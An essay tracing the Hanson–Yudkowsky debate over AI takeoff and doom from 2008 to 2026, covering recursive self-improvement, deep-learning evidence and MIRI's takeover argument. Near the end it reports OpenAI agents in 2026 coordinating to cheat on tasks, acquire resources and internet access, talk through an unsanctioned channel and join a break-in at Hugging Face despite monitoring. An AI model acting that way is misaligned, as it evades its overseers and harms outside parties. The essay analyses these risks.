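# Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI doom, from the 2008 foom debate to 2026

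## The 2008 debate over a sudden, local takeoff

From June to December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated what would happen once machines could think as well as people. They argued in posts and comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. The debate was about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky thought one AI system might improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world, which would make the takeoff local. Hanson expected a global takeoff, in which many systems, firms and the economy speed up together.

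Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University who had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute studied self-improving AI and hoped to build a system whose goals its programmers had made safe in advance, which Yudkowsky called a Friendly AI. He later argued that AI built with present methods would kill everyone.

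Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, though neither claimed to know the decade. Both expected it to change the world more than almost anything before it. Hanson put the chance at less than 1% that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Two weeks later, Yudkowsky said he thought a fast, local jump was "likely".

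### What Yudkowsky meant by foom

Yudkowsky called this jump "foom" and defined it on 1 December 2008. It would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and it would leave one system far smarter than anything else around. He thought that system could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop, probably including molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule.

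Yudkowsky noted that most critics objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". Hanson's own forecast was also very fast by ordinary standards, so speed alone does not separate the two men. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions, that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years rather than weeks. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping it secret for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of.

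### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky began by treating intelligence as optimization power, the ability to hit a small target in a very large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging the parts of a car will almost never produce something that drives, but an engineer can reliably build a working car. Natural selection, without any foresight, has produced things much more intricate than a car.

Yudkowsky argued that for nearly all of history, the optimizer stayed the same while its products changed. Cats, for example, did not change how natural selection works, and people invented science with much the same brains as the first farmers had. A few innovations, such as sexual reproduction, changed the process of optimization, and he thought everything went faster afterwards.

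Yudkowsky drew his evidence that a mind's design matters from comparing humans with chimpanzees, which share about 95% of our DNA and whose line split from ours only a few million years ago. A human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate our size, with a prefrontal cortex about six times as large. That fairly modest difference produced language, cities and nuclear physics. Yudkowsky inferred that changes in architecture, the basic design of a mind as opposed to what it has learned, can bring enormous changes in ability. He also saw no sign that better brains had become harder to find, since evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. But in *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) called this only a light suggestion, because a few million years leaves room for many separate adaptations, and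 the path of evolution might not apply to machines that programmers build.

Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. He thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights, so a team that had the missing insights could leap past teams that did not.

Hanson doubted this, and the two argued over what to learn from the work of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat had written EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used for revising rules. It won a championship in a war game but then stopped making progress. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and he then built Cyc, a vast hand-entered store of common sense. Hanson found that lesson plausible. If AI mainly lacks content, his word for accumulated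 knowledge, skills and small innovations, then a better architecture will not set off a foom. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO had lacked insight. He thought Cyc contained sentences but almost no knowledge, and wrote that he would not fear it even on a computer the size of the Moon.

Finding a better way to store and retrieve memories is an ordinary programming problem, but a capable AI that itself runs on such a method could install the improvement and become better at solving the next problem. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky compared it to a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, total receipts grow in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the owner buys more bonds with it, growth depends on the amount already held, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which is the exponential growth of compound interest. He expected the loop to close fully once an AI could do AI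 theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook.

He also expected plenty of idle hardware to be available at that point. Processors ran at two billion steps a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second. The internet was full of poorly defended computers that an AI might take over. *Hard Takeoff* compares the growth of hominid brains, which took about five million years to grow fivefold, with an AI that spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

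### The arithmetic of a chain reaction

Yudkowsky's favourite illustration was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The average number of new fissions caused by each fission is called *k*.

If each unit of self-improvement makes *k* further units possible, one initial unit leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. For any *k* below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − *k*), so one unit becomes 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. When *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

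One of Yudkowsky's examples fits the series formula exactly, with *k* at 0.2. An optimizing compiler makes other programs run faster, so one might run it on itself. Suppose it gains 20% the first time, and the faster version then finds a little more to improve. The total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006. Its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. At 0.9994 the reaction would have died away, though the pile would have looked almost the same. Yudkowsky argued that a small change in an AI might likewise carry it over a threshold.

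A *k* above 1 means that growth continues, but it doesn't determine how fast. Fermi's reaction was slow only because it depended on a small share of neutrons that were released late. If the promptly released neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An economy that reinvests its output also grows without an obvious limit, but over years. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about how long each cycle of growth takes, and whether it happens within one machine or across the whole world.

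Yudkowsky held that a self-improving AI would either flatline or foom. A smooth climb at a human pace would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he thought an unlikely coincidence. In the comments on *Hard Takeoff*, a reader named Phil asked how someone who refused to make quantitative predictions could rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky answered that you can expect an asteroid to miss a small region of space without being able to plot its path. Another commenter objected that the compound-interest equation doesn't make slow growth unlikely, because the growth rate *m* can take any value and a slow exponential is as good a solution as a fast one. This seems right. The equation gives no reason to expect a foom until somebody estimates *m*, and Yudkowsky's case for a high value rested on fast hardware and his reading of evolution.

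A commenter called luzr challenged the idea of recursive self-improvement. luzr argued that a working AI's code would probably be small and already well optimized, and that its mind would consist mostly of a huge number of learned numerical connections. The AI might understand these connections no better than we understand our own. luzr granted that it could still build a better successor.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the question as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more thinking you get by using thinking to make larger, faster or better-designed minds. He sketched three answers.

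- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each further gain costs exponentially more work, so the return on an amount of work *w* is only log(*w*). Put in 1,000 units and you get back about 6.9. Reinvest those and the return rises to about 6.91, where it sticks. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI adds to an economy that already grows by reinvestment. No single system contributes more than a tiny part of total progress, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.
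- **Explosion (*k* well above 1, with short cycles).** One AI rewrites its software or gets hold of more computers, and has no need to wait for anyone to build a new chip factory.

In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its return-on-investment curves so that historical evidence could rule some of them out. He calls the matter an open problem in the title of the last section, which is fair, since he argued for an intelligence explosion informally and did not derive it.

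### Hanson's argument

Hanson began with the history of growth, in which he saw long stretches of steady exponential growth broken by rare jumps to a much faster mode. These jumps came with the appearance of humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. By his estimates, the human population doubled roughly every quarter of a million years under foraging, the farming economy about every thousand years and the industrial economy about every fifteen. If another jump resembled the earlier ones, the change would take a few years at most, and the new economy would double every week to month. He thought such a jump would be substantially overdue within a century. Asked how surprised he would be if the pattern broke, he gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half.

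Hanson expected no single project to win such a transition, because useful knowledge leaks to competitors. Chimpanzees could not copy the genes behind the human brain, so humans kept the whole advantage. Farmers and industrialists could copy one another, so the pioneers' lead stayed much smaller. He listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between competitors, including lumpiness (how far progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones), shared technical standards, and the need to buy inputs from rivals. Yudkowsky replied that people could not use an AI's discoveries, since nobody can install an improved cortex. That reply covers only humans, and Hanson asked why discoveries would not spread among the *other* AIs, and why an AI with better ideas would go to war when it could trade.

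Hanson's best-known thought experiment concerned a firm he named UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good at improving one another. The firm keeps the improvements to itself, uses each generation of tools to make the next, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

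Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this when he proposed in 1962 that his team use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more key ideas would have saved it, because he thought tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

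Yudkowsky's explanation was that Engelbart's *k* was far too low. The hard part of writing happens in the brain, where a mouse doesn't help. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour goes into fighting the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it makes only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds it up by half a percent. This is a good answer about Engelbart, but it also limits Yudkowsky's own argument, because the same arithmetic applies to any AI project that still depends on the rest of the world for its chips, software and ideas. His argument needs an AI that can do nearly all of that work itself.

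In 2010 Hanson returned to the point with a parody in which some very clever people discover a deep mathematical theory of cities, design a city far better than New York, and use the profits to take over the world. He wrote that nobody fears this, because making a city work well depends on getting a great many details right, and he thought the same was true of minds.

Hanson also expected a different kind of machine to come first: the em, or whole brain emulation, which is a scanned human brain run as software. He guessed that the technology was two to six decades away. Many groups would race to build an em, but he could not imagine many different ways to do it, so he doubted that the winner would be much more than a year ahead. He expected engineers to soon find large savings in running costs, after which further savings would get harder. Eventually someone would sell ems, the methods would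 leak, and ems would speed up the whole economy. The leading nation might dominate as Britain did during the Industrial Revolution.

Shulman thought Hanson's scenario was far too calm. He argued that a project could scan a few loyal experts and copy them into millions of workers with the same aims, forming a stronger cartel than any human firm could. A government that understood this would seize the project before it sold anything. Hanson answered that copies would fight and split into factions, as twins and ideologues do, and told Shulman that his comments sounded paranoid. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who understood emulations well enough to make them a thousand times cheaper could also make them smarter, which would lead to the intelligence explosion Hanson had left out.

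### The quarrel over method

By late November both men could see that they disagreed about what counts as a good argument. Hanson relied on concepts from the study of economic growth because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades on many cases. He complained that Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had worked out himself, which few others had adopted and nobody had proven on a wide range of events.

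Yudkowsky agreed that past cases are the best guide when a problem resembles many earlier ones, as when predicting that a building project will overrun, but he did not think self-improving AI was that kind of problem. When the causes change, he argued, you have to reason from the causes, and you should trust only rough conclusions where the support heavily favors one side. His example was Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power per chip, which human engineers produced. If better-designed minds running a million times faster replaced those engineers, he argued, progress should speed up regardless of the past trend, though he would not say by how much.

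Hanson tried to test this against history. If changes to the optimizer matter most, the rise of human culture should be by far the largest speed-up, with smaller ones at writing and science. He found that humans, farming and industry brought jumps of similar size, and he thought it implausible that writing had caused farming. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into the theory. He argued that farming had mattered because it led to writing and full-time specialists, and that growth in population or output is a poor measure of how fast a search process improves. Hanson then asked why, if such changes had not caused past speed-ups, anyone should worry that the next such change would cause one.

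Yudkowsky never fully replied to that, and it is the weakest point in his side of the exchange, because a theory that fits almost any history gains little support from history. But Hanson's record held only a handful of jumps, and he gave the pattern up to an even chance of breaking. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson (2013) still recommended the economic growth literature as the right place to find and sharpen categories for thinking about broadly capable systems.

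### The 2011 debate at Jane Street

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it.

This left their dispute narrower than it had been in 2008. Hanson now focused on how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. He accepted that the danger would be real if a few very big ones remained, because a team that found one could build an AI that found the next before all its rivals combined could, and so on. But he had suggested in 2008 that the size of insights probably follows something like a power law, with many small insights and very few large ones, and he saw no reason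 to think insights about thinking were an exception.

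## What deep learning showed about the 2008 predictions

Hanson and Yudkowsky had few AI systems to test their theories on when they first argued. Deep learning, which took over most of AI after 2012, gave them many more. In this method, programmers train a large neural network, a web of adjustable numerical connections, on data or experience instead of writing out its rules. People still argue about whose predictions the results support.

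### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the Google-owned lab DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. DeepMind had trained earlier versions on expert games, but this one learned only by playing against itself and was superhuman after three days. It was also simpler, with a single network to suggest moves and judge positions, while the earlier AlphaGo used a separate network for each.

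In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. Players had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind made a stronger program without using any of it. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, the need for this kind of accumulated knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains. Hanson had also expected AI companies to depend on components from many other firms, but one lab pulled ahead with a fairly simple system. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who couldn't copy it lacked either Google's special chips or DeepMind's expertise.

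Yudkowsky was also struck by how fast Go programs had improved. Within two years, they went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without improving their own designs. He admitted that he had not seen this coming and had lost money betting against such fast progress. He expected the objection that Go is a closed game in which a program can practise forever, and answered that humans had still needed centuries to learn it. If Hanson's side now thought the real world was full of facts that even a very fast learner couldn't pick up quickly, he wanted them to write that assumption down, because he thought the world would end if it was false.

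Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple general tool. Computer science already had plenty of these, such as linear regression and methods for sorting lists, and each was superhuman at its own job. But programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and their main difficulty is managing that complexity. He thought a system as broad as the world economy would need such combinations too, so finding the last simple tool would not let a team foom. He agreed that a foom might follow if a few obvious combinations were enough for nearly every task. He didn't believe they were, but said nobody could easily prove either view wrong.

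Hanson was right that success at one board game is weak evidence of ability across a whole economy. He said the complexity of the strongest broad systems would be better evidence, and over the next few years that evidence tended to count against his view.

### GPT-3 and "Foom Update"

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a network trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without a separate part built for each task. Yudkowsky later said that his predictions had held up better than Hanson's, and that what happened was even further from Hanson's predictions than his own had been. By his account, Hanson had thought AI would need separate training for each field, while GPT-3 generalized more, with a simpler design, than Yudkowsky had argued for.

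Yudkowsky seems right about Hanson, but it is less clear that he predicted this himself. He remembered arguing in the debate that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and can design cars anyway. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the LessWrong writer 1a3orn (2023) searched the collected debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. 1a3orn did find Yudkowsky saying that an AI able to do biology research as well as a human would also be able to learn many other jobs. That prediction is about the breadth of an AI's abilities and doesn't address how simple its design would be.

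Yudkowsky also admitted he was surprised by how much AI's abilities had grown from more compute alone, with no recursive self-improvement. This counts against his original story. He could now imagine a system reaching human level or somewhat beyond this way. He also thought it more plausible that AI might stay at such levels for a while before any foom began, though he wasn't sure this would help anyone.

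In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson granted that the new systems used fairly simple designs and did well on an impressively wide range of tasks, and that architecture substantially influenced their performance. But he wrote that they did almost no self-improvement, and that their values were simple and separate from the rest of the system. The best systems were also not much better than the second and third best, which he took as evidence against one system leaving all others behind. He considered all of this evidence weak because he thought human-level AI was still a long way off.

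His point about values is doubtful. Programmers do write a simple training goal separately from the network, but training shapes a language model's behaviour through the same connections that hold its knowledge, so nobody can point to a separate part that contains its values. His observation about self-improvement was fair in 2022, but AI has since begun to do AI research.

### Cyc and brain emulations

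1a3orn searched the collected debate for predictions that later events could settle, and for each one asked whether Hanson's or Yudkowsky's readers would have been more surprised by what happened. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall.

Yudkowsky clearly won the argument about Cyc, a hand-entered database of common-sense knowledge. Hanson had praised its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky proposed a test: replace every English name in a program with a random symbol and see what the program can still do. A chess computer would play just as well, but he thought Cyc would be left with a little mathematics and nothing about the real world. Modern language models don't need anything from Cyc and are far more capable.

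Two other statements by Hanson make his error worse. In the comments on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), Zack M. Davis quoted Hanson's prediction that AIs able to use Cyc would be "feasible well before AIs that can parse and use random human writings". Davis also quoted Hanson calling it "pure fantasy" that a well-chosen mathematical design and plenty of raw data could be enough to make a machine as intelligent as a person. One of 1a3orn's commenters defended Cyc as the right but slower path and called language models toys that cannot reason, a defence that looks much weaker now than it did in 2023.

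1a3orn also judged Yudkowsky right that AI would arrive before ems, but counted this as a small win because Hanson had thought ems only slightly more likely to come first and both men had been very unsure about dates. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, likewise thought that machine learning had outpaced brain uploading and left Hanson's scenario looking less likely. Hanson disagreed, writing in *Foom Update* that the new systems gave little evidence about whether AI or ems would come first.

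### Whether abilities spread between AIs

A takeoff is more likely to be local if AIs cannot easily use what other AIs have learned. In 2008 Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could trade knowledge, because their designs varied so much. He thought the problem would remain even for two AIs that had the same design but learned about apples separately: "their thoughts are effectively written in a different language". Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out in "a dizzying variety of styles" and then converge, which makes sharing easier.

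1a3orn called Hanson the clear winner. Most of the field had settled on neural networks, and largely on one kind, the transformer. Engineers routinely reused parts of one network in another and could merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their connection strengths.

Several commenters thought this verdict was backwards. One replied that averaging works only for image generators. Another cited papers in which it worked for language models, but only for those that shared a starting point and early training, which most large language models do not. A third pointed out that developers mostly train new models from scratch and throw the old ones away, which you would expect on Yudkowsky's view but not on Hanson's.

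Developers have continued to train leading AI systems from scratch. Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023) found that reusing an old model to train a new one can save money but probably adds only modestly to what AI can do. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) still treated training from scratch as the norm, and examined how much it would slow down an AI that was improving its successors.

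But developers can transfer abilities between models without copying any internal parts, by training one model on another's outputs. Hobbyists were doing this in 2023 with text from GPT-4. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used outputs from its reasoning model, R1, to train smaller models that Meta and Alibaba had released. The student model does not need the same design as its teacher or access to the teacher's internals. Yudkowsky was largely right that separately trained networks don't share an internal language, but this has been much less of a barrier to transferring abilities than he expected.

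Yudkowsky also predicted that if AI projects kept using incompatible designs, "any self-improvements will definitely stay put, not spread". 1a3orn again sided with Hanson, because a better transformer helps with speech, text and images alike. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky meant an AI improving its own thinking, which today would mean changing its learned connections, and that such a change is almost useless to a different network. That reading is reasonable, but Yudkowsky's prediction depended on designs staying incompatible, and Hanson had correctly expected them to converge.

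### Algorithms against compute

Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter far more than compute. In 2008 he roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could run on an ordinary desktop of the time, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds "when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously".

1a3orn thought this was the most important thing Hanson got right. Histories of deep learning usually start in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Its creators combined techniques others had invented and used graphics chips to train a much larger network in about a week. For the rest of the decade, the compute used in large training runs doubled about every six months.

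According to figures in the comments, between 2012 and 2020 better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of about 44, while the compute used in a large training run grew by a factor of more than 10,000. Multiplied together, these give an increase in effective compute of at least 440,000 times. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for at most 29% of that increase, since log(44)/log(440,000) is about 0.29.

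This is only a rough split. The figure of 44 comes from a single image-recognition test, and one commenter denied that it measured general progress. Another commenter cited estimates for computer vision in which compute grew by a factor of about 4 a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.3 to 10. By those estimates, either compute or algorithms could have mattered more.

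The same figures imply that much of the growth in compute came from higher spending. The price of a given amount of compute fell by a factor of less than 44 over the period, so better algorithms contributed more than cheaper hardware did. To get 10,000 times more compute, developers must have spent more than 200 times as much per run. So far progress has needed a lot of money and many machines, whereas Yudkowsky had imagined an AI growing powerful on a computer in a basement.

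His defenders imagined sending modern AI technology back to 2008. One commenter argued that researchers given the recipe for a small language model could have built the hardware and got it working within a year, but that with only today's computers they would have needed many years to invent the recipe. 1a3orn would also have chosen the recipe, but asked what important AI had ever worked without a great deal of compute, and nobody gave a convincing example.

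Another commenter pointed out that a trained language model can run on a laptop. 1a3orn replied that models small enough to do so were much less capable than GPT-4, and that running a trained model is not the same as learning, which Yudkowsky's estimate seemed to include.

Yudkowsky attributed the field's reliance on compute to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers". On this view, a human-level program for a 1996 desktop may exist, and people aren't clever enough to write it. Nothing since 2008 rules that out, but the history of deep learning doesn't support it either. Even if his claim about what is possible is true, it was a poor guide to what people would build.

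### Human knowledge and big insights

1a3orn found it harder to say who was right about the importance of human content. Hanson had argued that if some people had better brains but were left alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because of everything it had accumulated. Yudkowsky thought the right architecture could do without most of that. After AlphaGo Zero, he summed up his position as "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap".

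Go fits Yudkowsky's view, but language models fit Hanson's better. Developers train them on a large share of everything people have written, and choose the mixture with great care. Google's PaLM 2 report credited 18 people for work on data, more than for architecture. One commenter thought 1a3orn had been too cautious and would have sided with Hanson on this point, because the most useful systems relied so heavily on imitating people.

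Another commenter argued that a system that learns only to imitate human text, unlike one that learns through self-play, should struggle to get far beyond humans. A perfect imitator of chimpanzees, for example, would be no more capable than a chimpanzee.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for succeeding at a task, has since made language models a little more like AlphaGo Zero. In 2025 DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on problems whose answers a program could check, without first showing the model any worked solutions, and it became much better at mathematics. But DeepSeek had started from a network trained on an enormous amount of human text. That human content got the model to the point where it could learn by practice, which supports Hanson. If practice now takes such models far beyond human ability, that will support Yudkowsky.

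The last item was whether AI would need a few big insights or many small ones. In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed "about ten", with perhaps only one or two that really mattered, while Hanson expected thousands. 1a3orn leaned towards Hanson, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the idea behind the transformer was very simple and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in its compute. The commenter also expected someone to match GPT-4 within two or three years using very simple code and at most two new insights. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky ever said what counts as one insight, so the question is hard to settle.

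### Generality, timelines and the size of AI projects

Another of 1a3orn's commenters thought it was already clear only that Yudkowsky had been right about short timelines and very general designs, and that Hanson had been right about compute, huge capital investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had divided the credit in much the same way a year earlier, in the comments on Jotto999's post.

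Christiano was especially critical of Hanson's timelines. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human level in the past 20 years, and assumed progress would continue at the same rate. Melanie Mitchell, who studies reasoning by analogy, had put her field's progress at 5%. At that rate the whole distance would take 400 years. In 2022 Christiano gave one of OpenAI's models ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell had worked on, and it got nine right.

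But Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view of who would build powerful AI looked just as bad. In the debate, Yudkowsky had taken seriously the idea that a group of about nine people might build it and take over the world. By 2022 the leading projects cost billions of dollars, and Christiano found the idea even less plausible than it had been in 2008.

The commenter habryka, a developer of LessWrong, replied that small teams still did much of the best work, and that perhaps nine of the people at OpenAI could have made most of its progress on GPT-2. Ten months later Davis counted 290 listed contributors to GPT-4, and habryka accepted this as evidence against the claim. habryka also objected that an AI doesn't need to be as rich as the world to destroy it. A cheap biological weapon might be enough, so a takeover would not require the explosive economic growth that Christiano found implausible.

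## Hanson's case against doom since 2022, and the replies

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, as Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, but Yudkowsky had concluded that humanity wouldn't solve alignment, the problem of building AI that reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. Hanson remained a sceptic. In *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), he complained that the conversation about AI risk had grown much larger and that nobody in it had engaged with him for years.

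That changed after ChatGPT came out. In March and April 2023 Hanson restated his position in two essays and on several podcasts. The hosts of Bankless presented their episode with him, *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023), as a sequel to their gloomy interview with Yudkowsky.

### Yudkowsky's argument now

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder, *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*). A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at everything. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), a free introduction by Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky, Soares and three others, reaches the same conclusion in four steps.

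1. **AI will not stop at human ability.** MIRI relies on the same points Yudkowsky made in 2008: fast hardware, self-improvement and room to grow. The width of the birth canal limited how large a brain humans could evolve, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.
2. **It will pursue goals.** MIRI doesn't mean that it will have feelings, only that it will keep pushing the world towards some outcome. The chess program Stockfish always plays to win, and it changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them. Companies want AI that can carry a long project through surprises in the same way. For such a system, people who try to shut it down or change its goal are obstacles too.
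3. **The goals will be the wrong ones.** Developers adjust a network until its behaviour looks right, which doesn't tell them what goal lies behind the behaviour. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and what people ended up with was a taste for sweet and fatty food, which served them badly once they had invented junk food. Developers usually learn from such failures and try again. MIRI thinks they won't get a second try with a superintelligence.
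4. **The result will be lethal.** An AI could kill people without hating them, because it needs the resources they live on, because they might build a rival, or because its factories make the Earth too hot. As a lower bound, MIRI imagines a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as we do. They would get through almost 200 years of thinking a week, although MIRI grants that experiments would slow them down.

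Yudkowsky's case for doom has changed since 2008. He still expects self-improvement to speed up AI progress, but his argument no longer requires one project to outpace the rest of the world within weeks. Several companies could reach superintelligence over several years, and MIRI would still expect doom if none of them could control its AI's goals.

On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, pointed to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability they put at the level of a nation-state. They also described swarms of OpenAI agents that had coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. The agents' behaviour is the sort the second step predicts, and it is some evidence for the third, since OpenAI had not wanted agents that did this. The fourth step concerns much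 more capable systems.

### How many assumptions doom needs

Hanson's main objection is that doom by foom needs too many unlikely things to happen together. Hanson (2023), in *AI risk, again*, listed them:

- A small AI venture stumbles on a single innovation so potent that its system goes from tiny to more powerful than the rest of the world put together, including all the other AIs.
- The venture keeps everyone else from using the innovation in the meantime.
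- The system becomes far smarter in nearly every important area, and also extremely good at managing its own enormous internal coordination problems.
- It is a full agent with its own plans and goals, where most software is a tool.
- Its behaviour fitted its owners' goals well before the explosion, and afterwards has almost nothing to do with them.
- The owners' testing and monitoring fail to catch this, either because it happens too fast or because the system has been hiding its intentions.

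A month later, in *What are reasonable AI fears?* (Hanson, 2023), he put the chance of such a scenario at "much less than one percent". He argued that it is rare for an advance to be very lumpy, for a technology to improve abilities across the board, or for one project to keep a powerful technology secret for long, so a technology with all three traits should be rarer still.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely each assumption is. If there are six independent assumptions, each with a 40% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is about 0.4%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 26%. Anything that makes one assumption more likely may also make others more likely, which would further raise the chance that all six are true.

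Some of the six also look unnecessary. A reader of the April essay pointed out that an AI's goals don't need to change as it grows, because they could be wrong from the start. The same reader thought companies were already foolishly building agents, which by 2026 were among the industry's main products. Another reader noted that many people who fear AI expect a slow takeoff, which Hanson's figure doesn't cover. His list is a good argument against the foom scenario debated in 2008, but a weaker one against *The Problem*.

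Liron Shapira, who largely shares Yudkowsky's view, answered the March post within days in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (Shapira, 2023). He argued that a superintelligence wouldn't need to keep its secret from competitors, since it could build a more productive economy of its own from scratch. He also thought that its powers would far outweigh any internal coordination problems, and that even a system that looked like a tool would need only one small modification to become an agent.

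Hanson replied in the comments that Shapira had the order of events wrong. An AI becomes superintelligent only after it has grown, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control the early growth. Shapira's answers about rivals and coordination have the same problem, because they all describe an AI that has already won.

### Whether the owners would notice

Another commenter tried to fill the gap without assuming any superintelligence, arguing that developers in 2023 had no good measure of a model's dangerous abilities and that nothing in their training setups would stop a run that crossed some limit. Many of their staff, the commenter added, didn't believe abilities could increase suddenly. Even if a run stopped in time, managers might continue it, or an impatient employee might take the design to a less careful company.

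Hanson answered that businesses track their revenue closely and would quickly look into a problem that was driving customers away. The commenter said that a dangerous AI had no reason to misbehave in ways that cost its owner money before it was ready to take over. The commenter seems right, because a company that watches its revenue is likely to notice a product that disappoints customers but could easily miss one that is deceiving them.

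Events in 2026 were the first real test of this argument. In August the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that hundreds of them had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Yudkowsky and his colleagues, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May but didn't start hacking other companies until July, and OpenAI said little publicly until the end of that month.

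Hanson had thought that owners who heavily test and monitor a profitable AI would be quite unlikely to miss a radical change in it. A leading company with every reason to watch its agents did not stop them from organising against its rules, which should lower anyone's confidence in monitoring. But people found out while the agents were still far too weak to take over much. Hanson expects problems to appear this way, early enough to fix.

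### History as a guide to the next transition

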